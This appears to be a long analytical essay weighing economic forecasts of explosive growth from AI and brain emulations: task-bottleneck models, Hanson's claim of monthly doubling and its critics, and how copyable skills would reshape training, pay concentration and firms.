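Jones thinks the growth rate will rise slowly, because production depends on its weak links, the essential tasks that machines do badly. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models AI as capital that takes over a widening range of tasks, with the remaining tasks acting as bottlenecks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts numbers on this idea. Its key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and which it sets at 0.3. When the elasticity is below 1, every task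 is essential, and total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited.

They calculate that if machines did all the work of today's software with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by at most 2%, since software is about 2% of GDP. Infinite productivity in cognitive labor, which they take to be a third of GDP, would add a little under 20%. Erdil and Besiroglu get much larger gains from a similar formula. In one of their examples, automating 90% of tasks raises output 100-fold.

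| Share of the economy automated | Elasticity | Output if other tasks get no extra inputs (Jones and Tonetti) | Output if freed inputs move to other tasks (Erdil and Besiroglu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| One third | 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

The difference comes partly from the elasticity and partly from what happens to the workers and equipment that automation frees. A lawyer can retrain as an electrician, but a law office can't become a power station, so the true value lies between the last two columns. The elasticity is hard to estimate from data. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, but these describe substitution between capital and labor as a whole. Jones and Tonetti point out that this differs from substitution between tasks, because firms can also change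 which tasks they automate.

Their full model lets automation produce new ideas, which produce more automation. If machines keep improving 3.6 points a year faster than people, their estimate for US private business since 1950, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere outpace people by 9.5 points a year, as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060. In a later version, which Jones presented in May in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth reaches 13% in the fast case.

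The estimate of 3.6 points is very sensitive to the assumed rate of automation. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them in each period. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's figure, the estimate falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Long-run growth also depends on whether machines can do every task. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about the rate at which people improve, 0.5% a year in the model. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models automation that improves with data and finds that machines eventually take over all tasks, even when each task is essential.

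### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in *GATE* (2025), combines bottlenecks with depreciation, a fixed input such as land, and an extra cost for expanding capital quickly, all of which Hanson leaves out. The extra cost per dollar of new capital rises in proportion to the rate of expansion. If expanding by 4% a year adds 10% to the cost of new capital, for example, expanding by 40% adds 100%. General technology doesn't improve, so growth comes from adding capital and from AI, as investment in chips and research lets machines do more tasks.

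Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and reaches 30% when AI can do 50% to 70%. The model's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, twice the figure Jones and Tonetti use, and automation happens within a few years. Potlogea and Ho then add three assumptions that reduce growth: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With these, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

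The default settings also imply 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and an ideal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), attributes some of the unrealistic results to the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment. Epoch AI presents the results as conditional forecasts, not as its own predictions.

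In a reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because general-purpose robots should match human workers around 2030. After that, it argues, the elasticity between tasks will hardly matter, because the remaining weak links will be things like energy rather than human labor.

For emulations, the same question becomes when they will get good bodies. Without bodies, they could take over only cognitive work, and the table suggests that output would rise by 20% to 130%, even if they were unlimited in number and cost nothing. With cheap, capable bodies, human labor would be a weak link only where law or customers required a biological person, and growth would depend on how fast factories could build chips, bodies and power stations.

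## Checking the claim that output would double in weeks

Hanson's growth model gives a doubling time of 18 months, or just under six months with larger exponents. *The Age of Em* uses one month. Hanson bases the one-month figure on the historical trend in growth rates and on how long today's factories take to duplicate their own mass, not on the model.

### Extrapolating from earlier jumps

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years. The economic historian Brad De Long derived most of these estimates from population, since output roughly follows population when nearly everyone lives close to subsistence. Each curve combines several terms that grow at different constant rates. A slow term dominates until a faster one that started much smaller overtakes it. Hanson prefers a version with three terms and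 adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier comparison.

| What was growing | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Foraging economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | 2020 | 145 times |

If growth speeds up by one of these factors again, the doubling time falls from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

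That range is narrow mainly because of how Hanson combined the terms. His other version is a sum of four terms and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It splits the rise of industry into two steps, with doubling times of 58 and then 15 years, so the past jumps range from about 4-fold to 270-fold. The next doubling time could then be anything from under three weeks to four years. Hanson prefers three terms partly because the 58-year step is hard to interpret. An early announcement of the work, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a range of one month to four years. There are also only two past jumps in output to extrapolate from, because the first row of the table measures brain size. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

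Growth since then has been too slow for the three-term version. At the 2020 crossover, its formula puts growth halfway between the farming and industrial rates, at about 5.5% a year, which would double output in 12.5 years. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) finds that output actually took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article uses a more realistic doubling time of 15 years for the industrial era, which makes industrial growth 60 times as fast as farming growth. Another 60-fold jump would cut the doubling time from 15 years to three months. Only a 250-fold jump, like the one from foraging to farming, would cut it to three weeks.

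The dates are even less reliable. Hanson's 2001 paper quoted a median forecast of about 2025 for the change, and the growth-mode paper gives dates spanning more than a century. If industry multiplies output by as much as foraging or farming did, the next era should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. When Hanson refitted the three-term curve using only data up to 1900, the industrial doubling time was nearly the same, at 6.4 years, but the crossover moved from 2020 to about 2060.

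### A single accelerating curve

Growth may instead have sped up continuously, without separate eras. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a model in which the growth rate rises with output raised to the power 0.55, plus random shocks. Without the shocks, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. Because doubling times keep shrinking by this ratio, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and output in the model reaches infinity on a definite date. Roodman's median estimate is 2047, give or take 16 years.

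If output follows a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047, the first doubling after 2019 takes about nine years and the second about six. The doubling time falls to one month only about three months before the curve reaches infinity, when output is 5,000 times its 2019 level. The doubling time then keeps falling, so the curve supports further acceleration but gives no reason to choose Hanson's figure.

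Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and could explode or collapse. He doesn't expect infinite output. The model also fits the industrial era poorly. When Roodman predicted output at each date from earlier data only, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and output since 1990 was low relative to them. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population, and the curve reached infinity at November 13, 2026. But the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

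As Roodman describes it, Hanson's model with separate terms has the odd implication that the growth processes behind farming and industry were already present in our ape-like ancestors. The farming term doubles every 909 years, so before about 25,000 BC it would have been smaller than one person's output. Hanson's paper suggests a way to avoid this implication, since a new kind of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology.

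Both approaches depend on very poor data. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), traced a widely used set of population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. De Long's series uses the same estimates. Garfinkel found almost no evidence that growth was accelerating steadily before the Industrial Revolution, and thinks a one-off change fits the data at least as well. A commenter replied that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, where the data are better, and that a curve with three terms has more parameters to adjust, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it.

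Growth rates rose around the Industrial Revolution, so another large rise is possible. But the historical record is too limited to show whether the next doubling time would be a month or several years.

### How long factories take to copy themselves

The second argument, from Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, doesn't depend on ancient data. Hanson points out that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. The economy can't grow that fast because extra machines need extra workers, and the number of people grows slowly. If factories make the workers too, labor no longer limits growth. Economists call the result an AK model, because output is a constant, A, times capital, K. Capital can keep growing at a constant rate without new ideas, as long as people reinvest enough of the output.

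*The Age of Em* estimates the speed of copying from a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days (quoted in Caplan's 2016 Econlib review). The printer would copy itself in about a week if the other half took another three days, or in about five weeks if the other half took ten times as long. But the printer needs plastic, electricity and electronics from other industries, and an economy can double only if those industries double too.

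Suppose 90% of an economy's capital can double in a month, while the other 10%, such as power stations and chip plants, takes two years. If production needs the two kinds in fixed proportion, output also takes two years to double, because it can grow only as fast as the slow capital. An economy that starts with 90 fast units and 10 slow ones could have 180 fast units a month later but only 10.3 slow ones, enough to use 93 of the fast units. The other 87 stand idle, and output has risen by only 3%. A weighted average of the two growth rates gives a doubling time of about five weeks, which is wrong because it counts the idle units as if they added to output.

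The answer is much shorter if the fast capital can help build the slow kind.

| Why the slow 10% takes two years | Economy's doubling time |
|---|---|
| Only slow capital can make more slow capital | 24 months |
| It takes 24 times as much work, but any capital can do it | 3.3 months |
| It takes no extra work, but has to start two years ahead | 4.6 months |

The second row is a weighted average, 0.9 × 1 month + 0.1 × 24 months. In the third row, the economy doubles every 4.6 months, so it grows 37-fold in two years. Building a power station that opens in two years therefore takes the same share of today's capacity as building 37 stations would take of capacity at that later date. Replacing 24 with 37 in the average gives 4.6 months. Even in the best case, the doubling time more than triples if a tenth of the capital is slow to build.

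A new industry can avoid this problem for a while by using power stations built for the rest of the economy. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months. Hanson notes in his growth-mode paper that fast-growing sectors like this are common, but almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them.

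### The slowest links in a real economy

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates the doubling time from US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. Binder adds the equipment each industry uses, replaces workers with robots and computers, and calculates the fastest rate at which the system can expand. The calculated doubling time is about a year, or well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consume half of the output, it is 20 months. These results assume no new technology, so they directly test what happens when factories can make labor.

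Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* breaks the result down by industry. An industry's payback time is how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. These figures assume factories run as hard as they would in an emergency.

| Sector | Payback time |
|---|---|
| Solar electricity | 1.6 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days |
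| Iron and steel | 18 days |
| Computing | 10 days |

Machine tools copy themselves in about a month, which agrees with Hanson's estimate for factories, but *The Age of Em* applies that estimate to the whole economy. The whole economy takes seven months to double with today's mix of fuels, because every sector also has to supply all the others. If solar panels provide the electricity, doubling takes 17 months.

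Mines would slow growth less than power plants would. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder estimates that as deposits got worse, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per ton, but this would barely slow growth because mining is a small industry. Oil is the exception, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves.

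Chip plants are harder to assess. A commenter on Part 1 expected advanced chip production to be the main bottleneck because its supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of all capital and that producers can offset long lead times by expanding early, but conceded that the problem might not show up in the tables because they group chips into a larger sector. Chips would matter far more in an emulation economy. Binder's figures imply that replacing one worker takes about $3,300 of computing equipment, while the emulation costed earlier needs $55 million. Its hardware would have to get more than a thousand times cheaper before Binder's growth rates applied.

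### What it would take to reach a month

Adapting production to robots shortens the doubling time. Binder's central estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* is four to eight months, with factories that use cheaper, shorter-lived equipment. Hanson likewise expects capital to become less durable when growth is fast, since there is little point in building a machine to last 25 years if it will be a tiny part of the economy after one year.

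Power could be redesigned in the same way. Most of the material in a solar panel helps it survive decades outdoors. Binder's Part 4 describes a thin panel built to last one year, along with the storage and cables it needs. Even counting the factories that make it and up to twelve days of delay at every step, this system could double in ten days to a month. It depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and Binder leaves open whether robots, vehicles and chips could double as quickly. Growth at that pace also couldn't last long, because by Binder's figures, covering all the world's land with these panels would supply about 330 times today's power, a level that monthly doubling would reach in less than nine months.

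In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots will probably double one to five times for each doubling of its growth rate. If growth starts at one doubling a year and this pattern holds, it passes one doubling a month after the growth rate has doubled four times, which takes between two and nine years. At the slow end, though, the number of robots would by then have grown a millionfold. A commenter objected that they may have underestimated how long a solar-powered factory needs to collect enough energy to build its own replacement, which is the limit Binder later calculated.

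The economy would also start with the wrong equipment. The US puts about 13% of its output into physical capital. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder calculates that if all of that investment went into automated production, total output would take about five years to double for the first time. In Hanson's far more abrupt illustration of a new era, output grows by a larger factor within six years of the first noticeable effect than it did in the previous two million years.

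### Why faster minds add little

Hanson attributes growth this fast mainly to factories that can make labor, and also to stronger competition and the greater importance of computers. He calls it a myth that the growth comes from emulations thinking 1,000 times faster than people. Running costs rise in proportion to speed, so the money that pays for one lawyer at 1,000 times human speed could instead pay for 1,000 copies at human speed, which would do the same number of hours of legal work.

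Speed does help when one step has to wait for another. Suppose six months of the two-year wait for a power station is design work by a single team. If the team runs 1,000 times faster, the design takes about four hours, and the wait falls to 18 months. This reduces the economy's doubling time in the third row of the earlier table from 4.6 months to 3.7. Further increases in speed gain almost nothing, because the concrete still has to set and the trucks still have to arrive.

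### Caplan's disbelief

Bryan Caplan considers monthly doubling the craziest claim in the book. In his Econlib review, he lists zoning, regulation, natural resources and location among hundreds of possible bottlenecks, and adds that humans, working at human speed, would have to do any essential work that emulations did badly. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the annual growth rate. In a shorter Econlib post, he predicts that world output will never double in a year, whatever happens with AI.

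Hanson answered that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles delayed both jumps until people overcame them, he argued, and the first city or nation to overcome the obstacles this time might quickly dominate the world. Caplan responded in a second Econlib post that bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles, so monthly doubling requires overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks. Even if emulations exist, he thinks one in a million is a generous probability for monthly doubling, and he expects at least 95% of empirical growth economists to agree.

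Readers also asked who would buy so much output. Hanson replied in the comments on Caplan's review that an economy near subsistence mostly produces what its workers need to exist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. Demand for these grows with the number of emulations, so it doesn't depend on humans consuming more.

Caplan's prediction about annual doubling looks too confident. Binder gets a doubling time of about a year from existing production methods, if machines can do all the work. A forecaster who accepts emulations with cheap, capable bodies therefore needs a specific reason to expect much slower growth. Politics could be one, since Binder's tables don't account for resistance from zoning boards or from governments that feel threatened.

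Caplan has the stronger argument about monthly doubling. When Binder makes energy free in the model with today's fuels, the doubling time falls only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel then limit growth.

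## Planning training when skills can be copied

Employers can train one emulated surgeon and then run as many copies as they can afford, each starting with the skill, whereas every human surgeon has to be trained separately. In his 1994 essay, Hanson compares this to software, which costs a lot to write and very little to duplicate.

Suppose training an emulation for some trade costs $10 million, including tutors, and each copy then works 2,000 hours. Each hour of work costs another $20 to supply, including the cost of rest, as in the earlier examples.

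| Copies | Hours of work | Training cost per hour | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | $500 | $520 |
| 10,000 | 20 million | $0.50 | $20.50 |
| 10 million | 20 billion | $0.0005 | $20.00 |

If an emulation will be copied 10 million times, employers can afford to spend far more on training it than anyone spends on training a human. Making each copy 1% more productive is worth about 20 cents per copy per hour, or $4 billion over all the copies' work. For a human professional who bills $200 an hour for 30 years, a 1% improvement is worth about $120,000. With only ten copies, training costs 25 times as much as running them, so emulations would probably enter the smallest trades last.

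### Recovering the cost

Competition may prevent anyone from recovering the cost of training. With 10,000 copies, a wage of $20.50 would repay the $10 million. But once somebody has spent the money, a copy that is short of clients does better working for $20.40 than sitting idle, and another will then accept $20.30. The wage falls to $20, and an investor who expects this won't pay for the training.

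Hanson expects sellers of emulated labor, like software companies, to charge well above the cost of one more copy. In what appears to be his reply to a review of *The Age of Em*, he guesses that pay will typically be 10% above subsistence. If that whole premium, $2 an hour here, went toward training, a $10 million skill would need 5 million hours of work to pay for itself, or 2,500 copies working 2,000 hours each.

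A copy family can keep its wage up by limiting how many copies it makes. Hanson suggests that some families will decide this number centrally and no longer let individual copies copy themselves, while in others informal pressure may be enough. Rival families could still undercut them, but the cost of training keeps some rivals out. The next table, like the earlier cartel example, assumes that employers buy about 2% more hours when the wage falls by 1%.

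| Families with the skill | Wage | Hours employers must want at $40 for every family to recover $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40.00 | 500,000 |
| 2 | $26.67 | 1.3 million |
| 10 | $21.05 | 26 million |

A single family earns $20 above cost per hour, so 500,000 hours are enough. If a second family learns the trade, the wage falls to $26.67 and employers buy 2.25 times as many hours, but each family gets only half of those hours and earns $6.67 above cost per hour. A trade where employers would buy a million hours at $40 can therefore support one family but not two. Large trades can support many families, which brings the wage close to the running cost, while small trades stay expensive even without a cartel.

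A family could also license its skill, letting anyone run a copy for a fee of, say, $1 an hour. It would then need no hardware or clients of its own, but it would have to track the hours its copies worked on other people's computers, and some of those people would cheat.

Alternatively, an employer could pay for the training and keep the right to make copies. Employers today hesitate to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because the worker may leave. With emulations the risk is much greater, since one departing copy could be copied again for every competitor. Employer ownership therefore works best for skills that only one firm needs, or where courts will enforce a ban on outside copying. If the emulations borrow the money for training themselves, Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse anyone whose copies have deliberately defaulted, or could lend to the whole family of copies.

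All of these arrangements fail if somebody steals a copy. In his 2012 talk, Hanson pointed out that a thief could use a stolen mind to compete with its owner, which might wipe out the owner's investment in training. The temptation is greatest in small trades, since a thief avoids a training cost of $500 an hour in the first row of the opening table but only a twentieth of a cent in the last. Precautions in the 1994 essay include physical bodies with skulls that self-destruct when somebody breaks in, and a reluctance to travel by sending one's mind over a network without strong encryption.

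Another defense is to let anyone make copies, which leaves little reason to steal them. Hanson's talk describes "open source" emulations who do this, with a few restrictions, in return for the cost of their hardware. Other workers can then charge more than that only for being better than the open-source ones. Somebody still has to pay for an open-source lawyer's education, but this isn't a problem if she got it as a human before her scan.

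### Choosing whom to train

According to Hanson, employers want little variation among workers but a lot among trainees, because they will copy only the best trainees. Suppose a steady training course leads to an average output of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and a riskier course to an average of 90 with a standard deviation of 20. A school for humans would choose the steady course, since it has to find jobs for all its graduates. But on a bell curve, the best of 100 trainees is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the best trainee would have an output of about 125 from the steady course and about 140 from the risky one.

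The number of people worth training depends on how many copies of the best one will work. Suppose each standard deviation of ability adds 20% to output, or $4 to a $20 hour of work. With 10,000 copies, each extra trainee adds 50 cents to the cost of every hour worked, and the most profitable number to train is about five. With 10 million copies, it is about 2,000. Training them costs $20 billion, or $1 per hour worked, and the best of them produces about 69% more than average, if ability still follows a bell curve that far from the average. Trainees who aren't chosen for copying add to the cost, because they need other work or a retirement unless they agreed beforehand to end.

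Schools for human talent save money by choosing early. Elite schools, conservatories and sports academies typically select the top young performers and then intensify their practice in one discipline (Gullich, Barth and colleagues, 2025). This makes sense only if the best young performers largely become the best adults, which researchers had not systematically investigated until recently. An employer with a market for 10 million copies can afford to train many candidates fully and compare them, so it doesn't need to know whether early performance predicts later performance.

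Someone still has to pay for the search for talent. Autor (2026), in *Superstars & Mediocrities*, asks how much of the scarcity of talent is a failure to discover it, and notes that even mediocre talent can earn a large premium. This could happen, for example, if firms pay to try out ten novices, lose the best one to a rival, and learn to stick with familiar mediocre people. Copying makes a discovery far more valuable, but an investor who trains 2,000 people still needs the right to copy the best one.

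### The best age to work

The first people scanned will need to be skilled already, but Hanson expects later scans to be of young people, who learn better. The economist James Heckman developed a curve in which the return on training falls as learners get older. Souto-Maior and Stevens explain in *Bending the Heckman Curve* that it draws on evidence that many skills are easier to learn early in life. Young humans also have more years left to use what they learn. Copying removes this second advantage, because an employer can save an emulation at its best age and start new workers from that copy for as long as its skills are useful.

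The age of peak output depends on the field. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* puts it at about 30 in pure mathematics and theoretical physics, 40 in chemistry and psychology, and 50 in medicine, history and novel writing. *The Age of Em*, as quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), also finds differences within a field. Novelists who work experimentally tend to do their best work between 38 and 50, and those who work from a concept between 29 and 40.

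Hanson's typical age of 50 or more is at the upper end of these ranges, but it could still be right, because an emulated brain needn't decline physically and its employer pays for each year of experience only once. Human firms already seem willing to trade some ability for experience. Kecht, Lizzeri and Saidi (2026), in *Aging at the Very Top*, find that chief executives' age at appointment has risen sharply over several decades, mainly outside the largest listed firms. They attribute this to growing demand for general skills, which people acquire over longer and more varied careers.

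Hanson thinks experience eventually becomes a handicap. Complex systems tend to lose flexibility as they adapt to particular surroundings, so he expects emulations to become uncompetitive within a few subjective centuries, though nobody has lived long enough to test this. An employer with backups could replace an older worker with an earlier copy and lose only what the worker had learned after that copy was saved.

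### How quickly skills go out of date

A backup is worth keeping only while its skills are current. If jobs change at roughly the pace of the economy, how long a skill stays useful in the worker's subjective time depends on the economy's doubling time and the worker's running speed.

| Speed-up | Subjective time per doubling, if output doubles monthly | If output doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 1 year |
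| 15 | 15 months | 15 years |
| 180 | 15 years | 180 years |
| 1,000 | 83 years | 1,000 years |

Humans are used to an economy that doubles about every 15 years. If the economy doubles every month, an emulation must run at 180 times human speed to experience the same pace of change. Hanson expects emulations slower than 1,000 times human speed to see their jobs change before their careers end. But if output doubles yearly, which fits Binder's estimates better, an emulation at 83 times human speed would experience as much stability as one at 1,000 times human speed would with monthly doubling.

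Speed matters even more during training. Ten subjective years of study take less than four days at a speed-up of 1,000. A student running at human speed would see the economy double 120 times before graduating. But the first emulations may not be able to study so quickly. As Hanson noted in 1994, people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, and the first emulations' colleagues will mostly be human.

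An employer with slow workers can get the same hours of work from a skill in less time by running more copies at once. The 20 million hours in the second row of the opening table could come from 10,000 copies working for about half a year, or from 1.7 million copies working one twelve-hour day, if there is enough hardware and there are enough clients. Output can also double without jobs changing much. Hanson expects growth in an emulation economy to depend more on adding inputs and less on innovation than it does today, and a second identical factory needs the same skills as the first.

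In a 2000 online discussion, Robert Bradbury asked what good 15,000 copies of one accountant would do him when a rapidly changing economy needs workers who learn new skills faster than humans. Hanson (2000), in *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over*, answered that copies need only be as good as humans to earn as much, though he agreed that rapid change makes adaptability more valuable. Bradbury's objection is strong for a single firm, which may have no use for 15,000 accountants, but an investor who can hire copies out to the whole economy has a much larger market.

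### When to use short-task copies

Restarting workers from a backup every year keeps them at their best age but loses a year of learning each time. Using copies for short tasks loses what each copy learned in its day or hour of work, but saves on rest, as described earlier. Suppose a lawyer costs $10 an hour to run, works twelve-hour days five days a week, and spends a tenth of her working time on breaks. She works 54 of the 168 hours she runs each week, so an hour of her work costs $31. If she took no days off, it would cost $22. An hour of work from a copy made just after she has rested costs $10, which is lower by Hanson's factor of two or three.

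Fatigue limits how long such a copy should last. *The Age of Em*, as quoted in Slate Star Codex, says that mental performance falls by about 0.1% a minute during work and recovers by 1% a minute during rest. A copy that works for an hour therefore loses about 3% of its output, and Hanson expects many tasks to take about an hour.

Preparation time can cancel the saving. If a lawyer needs three hours to read a case file, a copy that must read it before doing one hour of work costs $40 per useful hour. But if she reads the file once and then splits into 20 copies that each work for an hour, each useful hour costs $11.50. Short-task copies are therefore best for work that many can start from the same point, such as drafting the separate parts of a large contract, and for jobs where nothing needs to carry over to the next day. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a surgeon who wakes up rested,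 operates until tired, and is then replaced by a new copy made from the same rested state.

Unlike that surgeon, who never improves, a plumber Hanson describes in his talk keeps learning. Every morning a thousand copies of the plumber each do a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor has the rest of the day off and remembers an easy life, yet an hour of plumbing costs only $10.11. The next day's thousand copies all remember the survivor's job, so they start with more experience.

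They will not remember the other 999, since Hanson assumes nobody can merge the memories of separate copies. The family could choose to keep the copy that learned the most that day, and the others could leave notes, but skills learned by practice are hard to write down. The loss is worse in Hanson's example of a software developer who splits into copies to write the parts of a large program. The copy who remains at the end must test and maintain a system he mostly doesn't remember writing.

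### Why a few copy families would earn most wages

In 1981, the economist Sherwin Rosen tried to explain why the best performers earn far more than rivals whom most audiences can hardly distinguish from them. *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement, 2002) describes Rosen's two conditions for such large pay gaps. First, lesser talent must be a poor substitute for greater talent, as in singing, where several mediocre performances don't add up to one outstanding one. Second, technology must let one performer serve a very large market, as the phonograph did for Enrico Caruso.

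Copying would let one worker's skill serve many customers at once in trades where that has never been possible. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) reports that actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times the median, while truck drivers at the same percentile earn only 1.4 times the median. A film can reach millions of people, but a human driver can drive only one truck at a time, whereas copies of the best driver could drive every truck.

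But the first condition often fails. If the best driver does 15% more work per hour than the runner-up, employers could replace 100 copies of the best driver with 115 copies of the runner-up, so the limit on premiums described earlier applies. If the runner-up costs $20 an hour, the best driver can charge at most $23, and at just under that price still gets all the work. In a trade that employs 10 million copies for 2,000 hours each, the extra $3 an hour comes to $60 billion for the family, though each copy earns only 15% more than its running cost. Copying thus concentrates jobs in a few families without giving individual workers superstar pay.

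The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine reached a similar conclusion about entertainment, in work that Clement summarizes. In their model, superstars emerge even under perfect competition. As reproduction gets cheaper, everyone's pay rises at first, then the least efficient performers are crowded out, and finally the best one gets the whole market.

In *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, Koenig (2020) tested Rosen's model using the spread of television in the United States. The launch of a local station multiplied top entertainers' audiences nearly fourfold and raised the top percentile's share of income by 50%, while lower-ranked entertainers lost income. This is good evidence that wider reach concentrates earnings. But one more viewer costs a broadcaster almost nothing, while one more hour of an emulation's work costs $20. Only the emulation's training is like a broadcast,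 in that it is paid for once and then shared at little extra cost, so forecasters can't use Koenig's figures to predict how unequal copies' pay would be.

Differences in pay are also a poor guide to how much better one worker is than another. Epoch AI estimates that superstar AI researchers may earn over a hundred times as much as an average postdoc, but knows of no good way to measure researcher quality. Usain Bolt won the 100 meters at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, a difference in speed of about 1%, and got most of the attention. A copy of a top researcher might therefore be only slightly more productive than a copy of an ordinary one. A slight advantage is still enough to concentrate work among copies of a few people if employers can detect it and the same person is best at most employers' versions of the job.

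Popularity may matter as much as ability. Adler (2005) writes in *Stardom and Talent* that economists disagree about how talent relates to success in the arts. Familiarity could also help emulations succeed. Hanson expects everyone to know the leading families by a single name, such as "John", and to discriminate against less common families.

Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Inequality* predicts that a few families will dominate each occupation. In 2012, Hanson estimated that perhaps 300 families would lead the whole economy, and in 2016 he raised the number to 1,000. That would be about one in 8 million people alive today, a group as exclusive as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medalists. Neither number follows from Rosen's model, and the pricing example above suggests that the true figure depends on the number and size of trades and how many one family can learn.

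The first people scanned might keep their lead for a long time. Hanson suggested in a 1994 essay that if scanning stays expensive while copying is cheap, copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost all jobs, because they would have more experience and a proven record. Copies of people scanned later would have younger minds that learn more easily, which would help them most when old skills stop being useful. He also notes that a large family of copies of one person may do badly in creative trades, since its members think so much alike.

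## Designing the firm

The families that fill most jobs in a trade could sell their copies' work by the hour, without an employer. A hospital would then have to find surgeons, nurses and cleaners every morning and agree on a price with each of them. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because they save the cost of finding people, bargaining with them and enforcing each deal. He concluded that a firm grows until doing one more job inside costs as much as buying it from outside.

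Costs inside a firm rise with its size, partly because managers have limited attention. In Luis Garicano's 2000 model of knowledge hierarchies, workers solve ordinary problems themselves and pass the hard ones up to somebody who knows more. If each worker passes up one problem an hour, and each problem takes 7.5 minutes of a manager's time, one manager can serve eight workers. If better training halves the number of problems passed up, the same manager can serve sixteen. IZA World of Labor's *Can firms oversee more workers with fewer managers?* also lists knowledgeable workers among the factors that widen a manager's span of control, the number of people who report directly to that manager. The span of control of US chief executives doubled between 1986 and 2008. An employer who spreads the cost of training over thousands of copies of an emulation can therefore also spend less on managers.

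Monitoring also gets easier. A manager of human lawyers often can't tell whether a slow one is lazy, less able or stuck with hard cases. But if a hundred copies of one lawyer, all made that morning, draft similar contracts and one finishes 20% fewer than the rest, lack of ability can't be the reason. Caplan expects owners to use this knowledge to make threats, but it would work just as well for setting bonuses.

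### Duplicating a whole team

In 1994 Hanson suggested that employers could copy whole groups of people who work well together, creating "team families". A copied surgical team would already know who speaks up, who double-checks and who needs reminding, which a new team has to learn. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) expects AI companies to do the same with small teams as good as the one that started SpaceX, and to put copies of them on a thousand projects at once. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who says excellent companies haven't already multiplied and taken over every market because they are made of people, who can't be copied.

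Suppose a well-matched team of five produces 10% more than five equally able strangers. If each stranger's work is worth $20 an hour, the match adds $10 an hour. Across 1,000 copies of the team working 2,000 hours each, it adds $20 million, so an employer can afford a long search for the right five. The employer couldn't try every combination, though, because 1,000 scanned people could form about eight trillion different teams of five. Employers would probably start with people who had worked together before they were scanned.

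Copying also weakens a team member's bargaining position. A human who leaves a close team takes away months of shared habits, and can use the threat of leaving to ask for a raise. But an employer who has a copy of an emulated worker archived last week, and the right to run it, can replace that worker with someone who remembers nearly everything.

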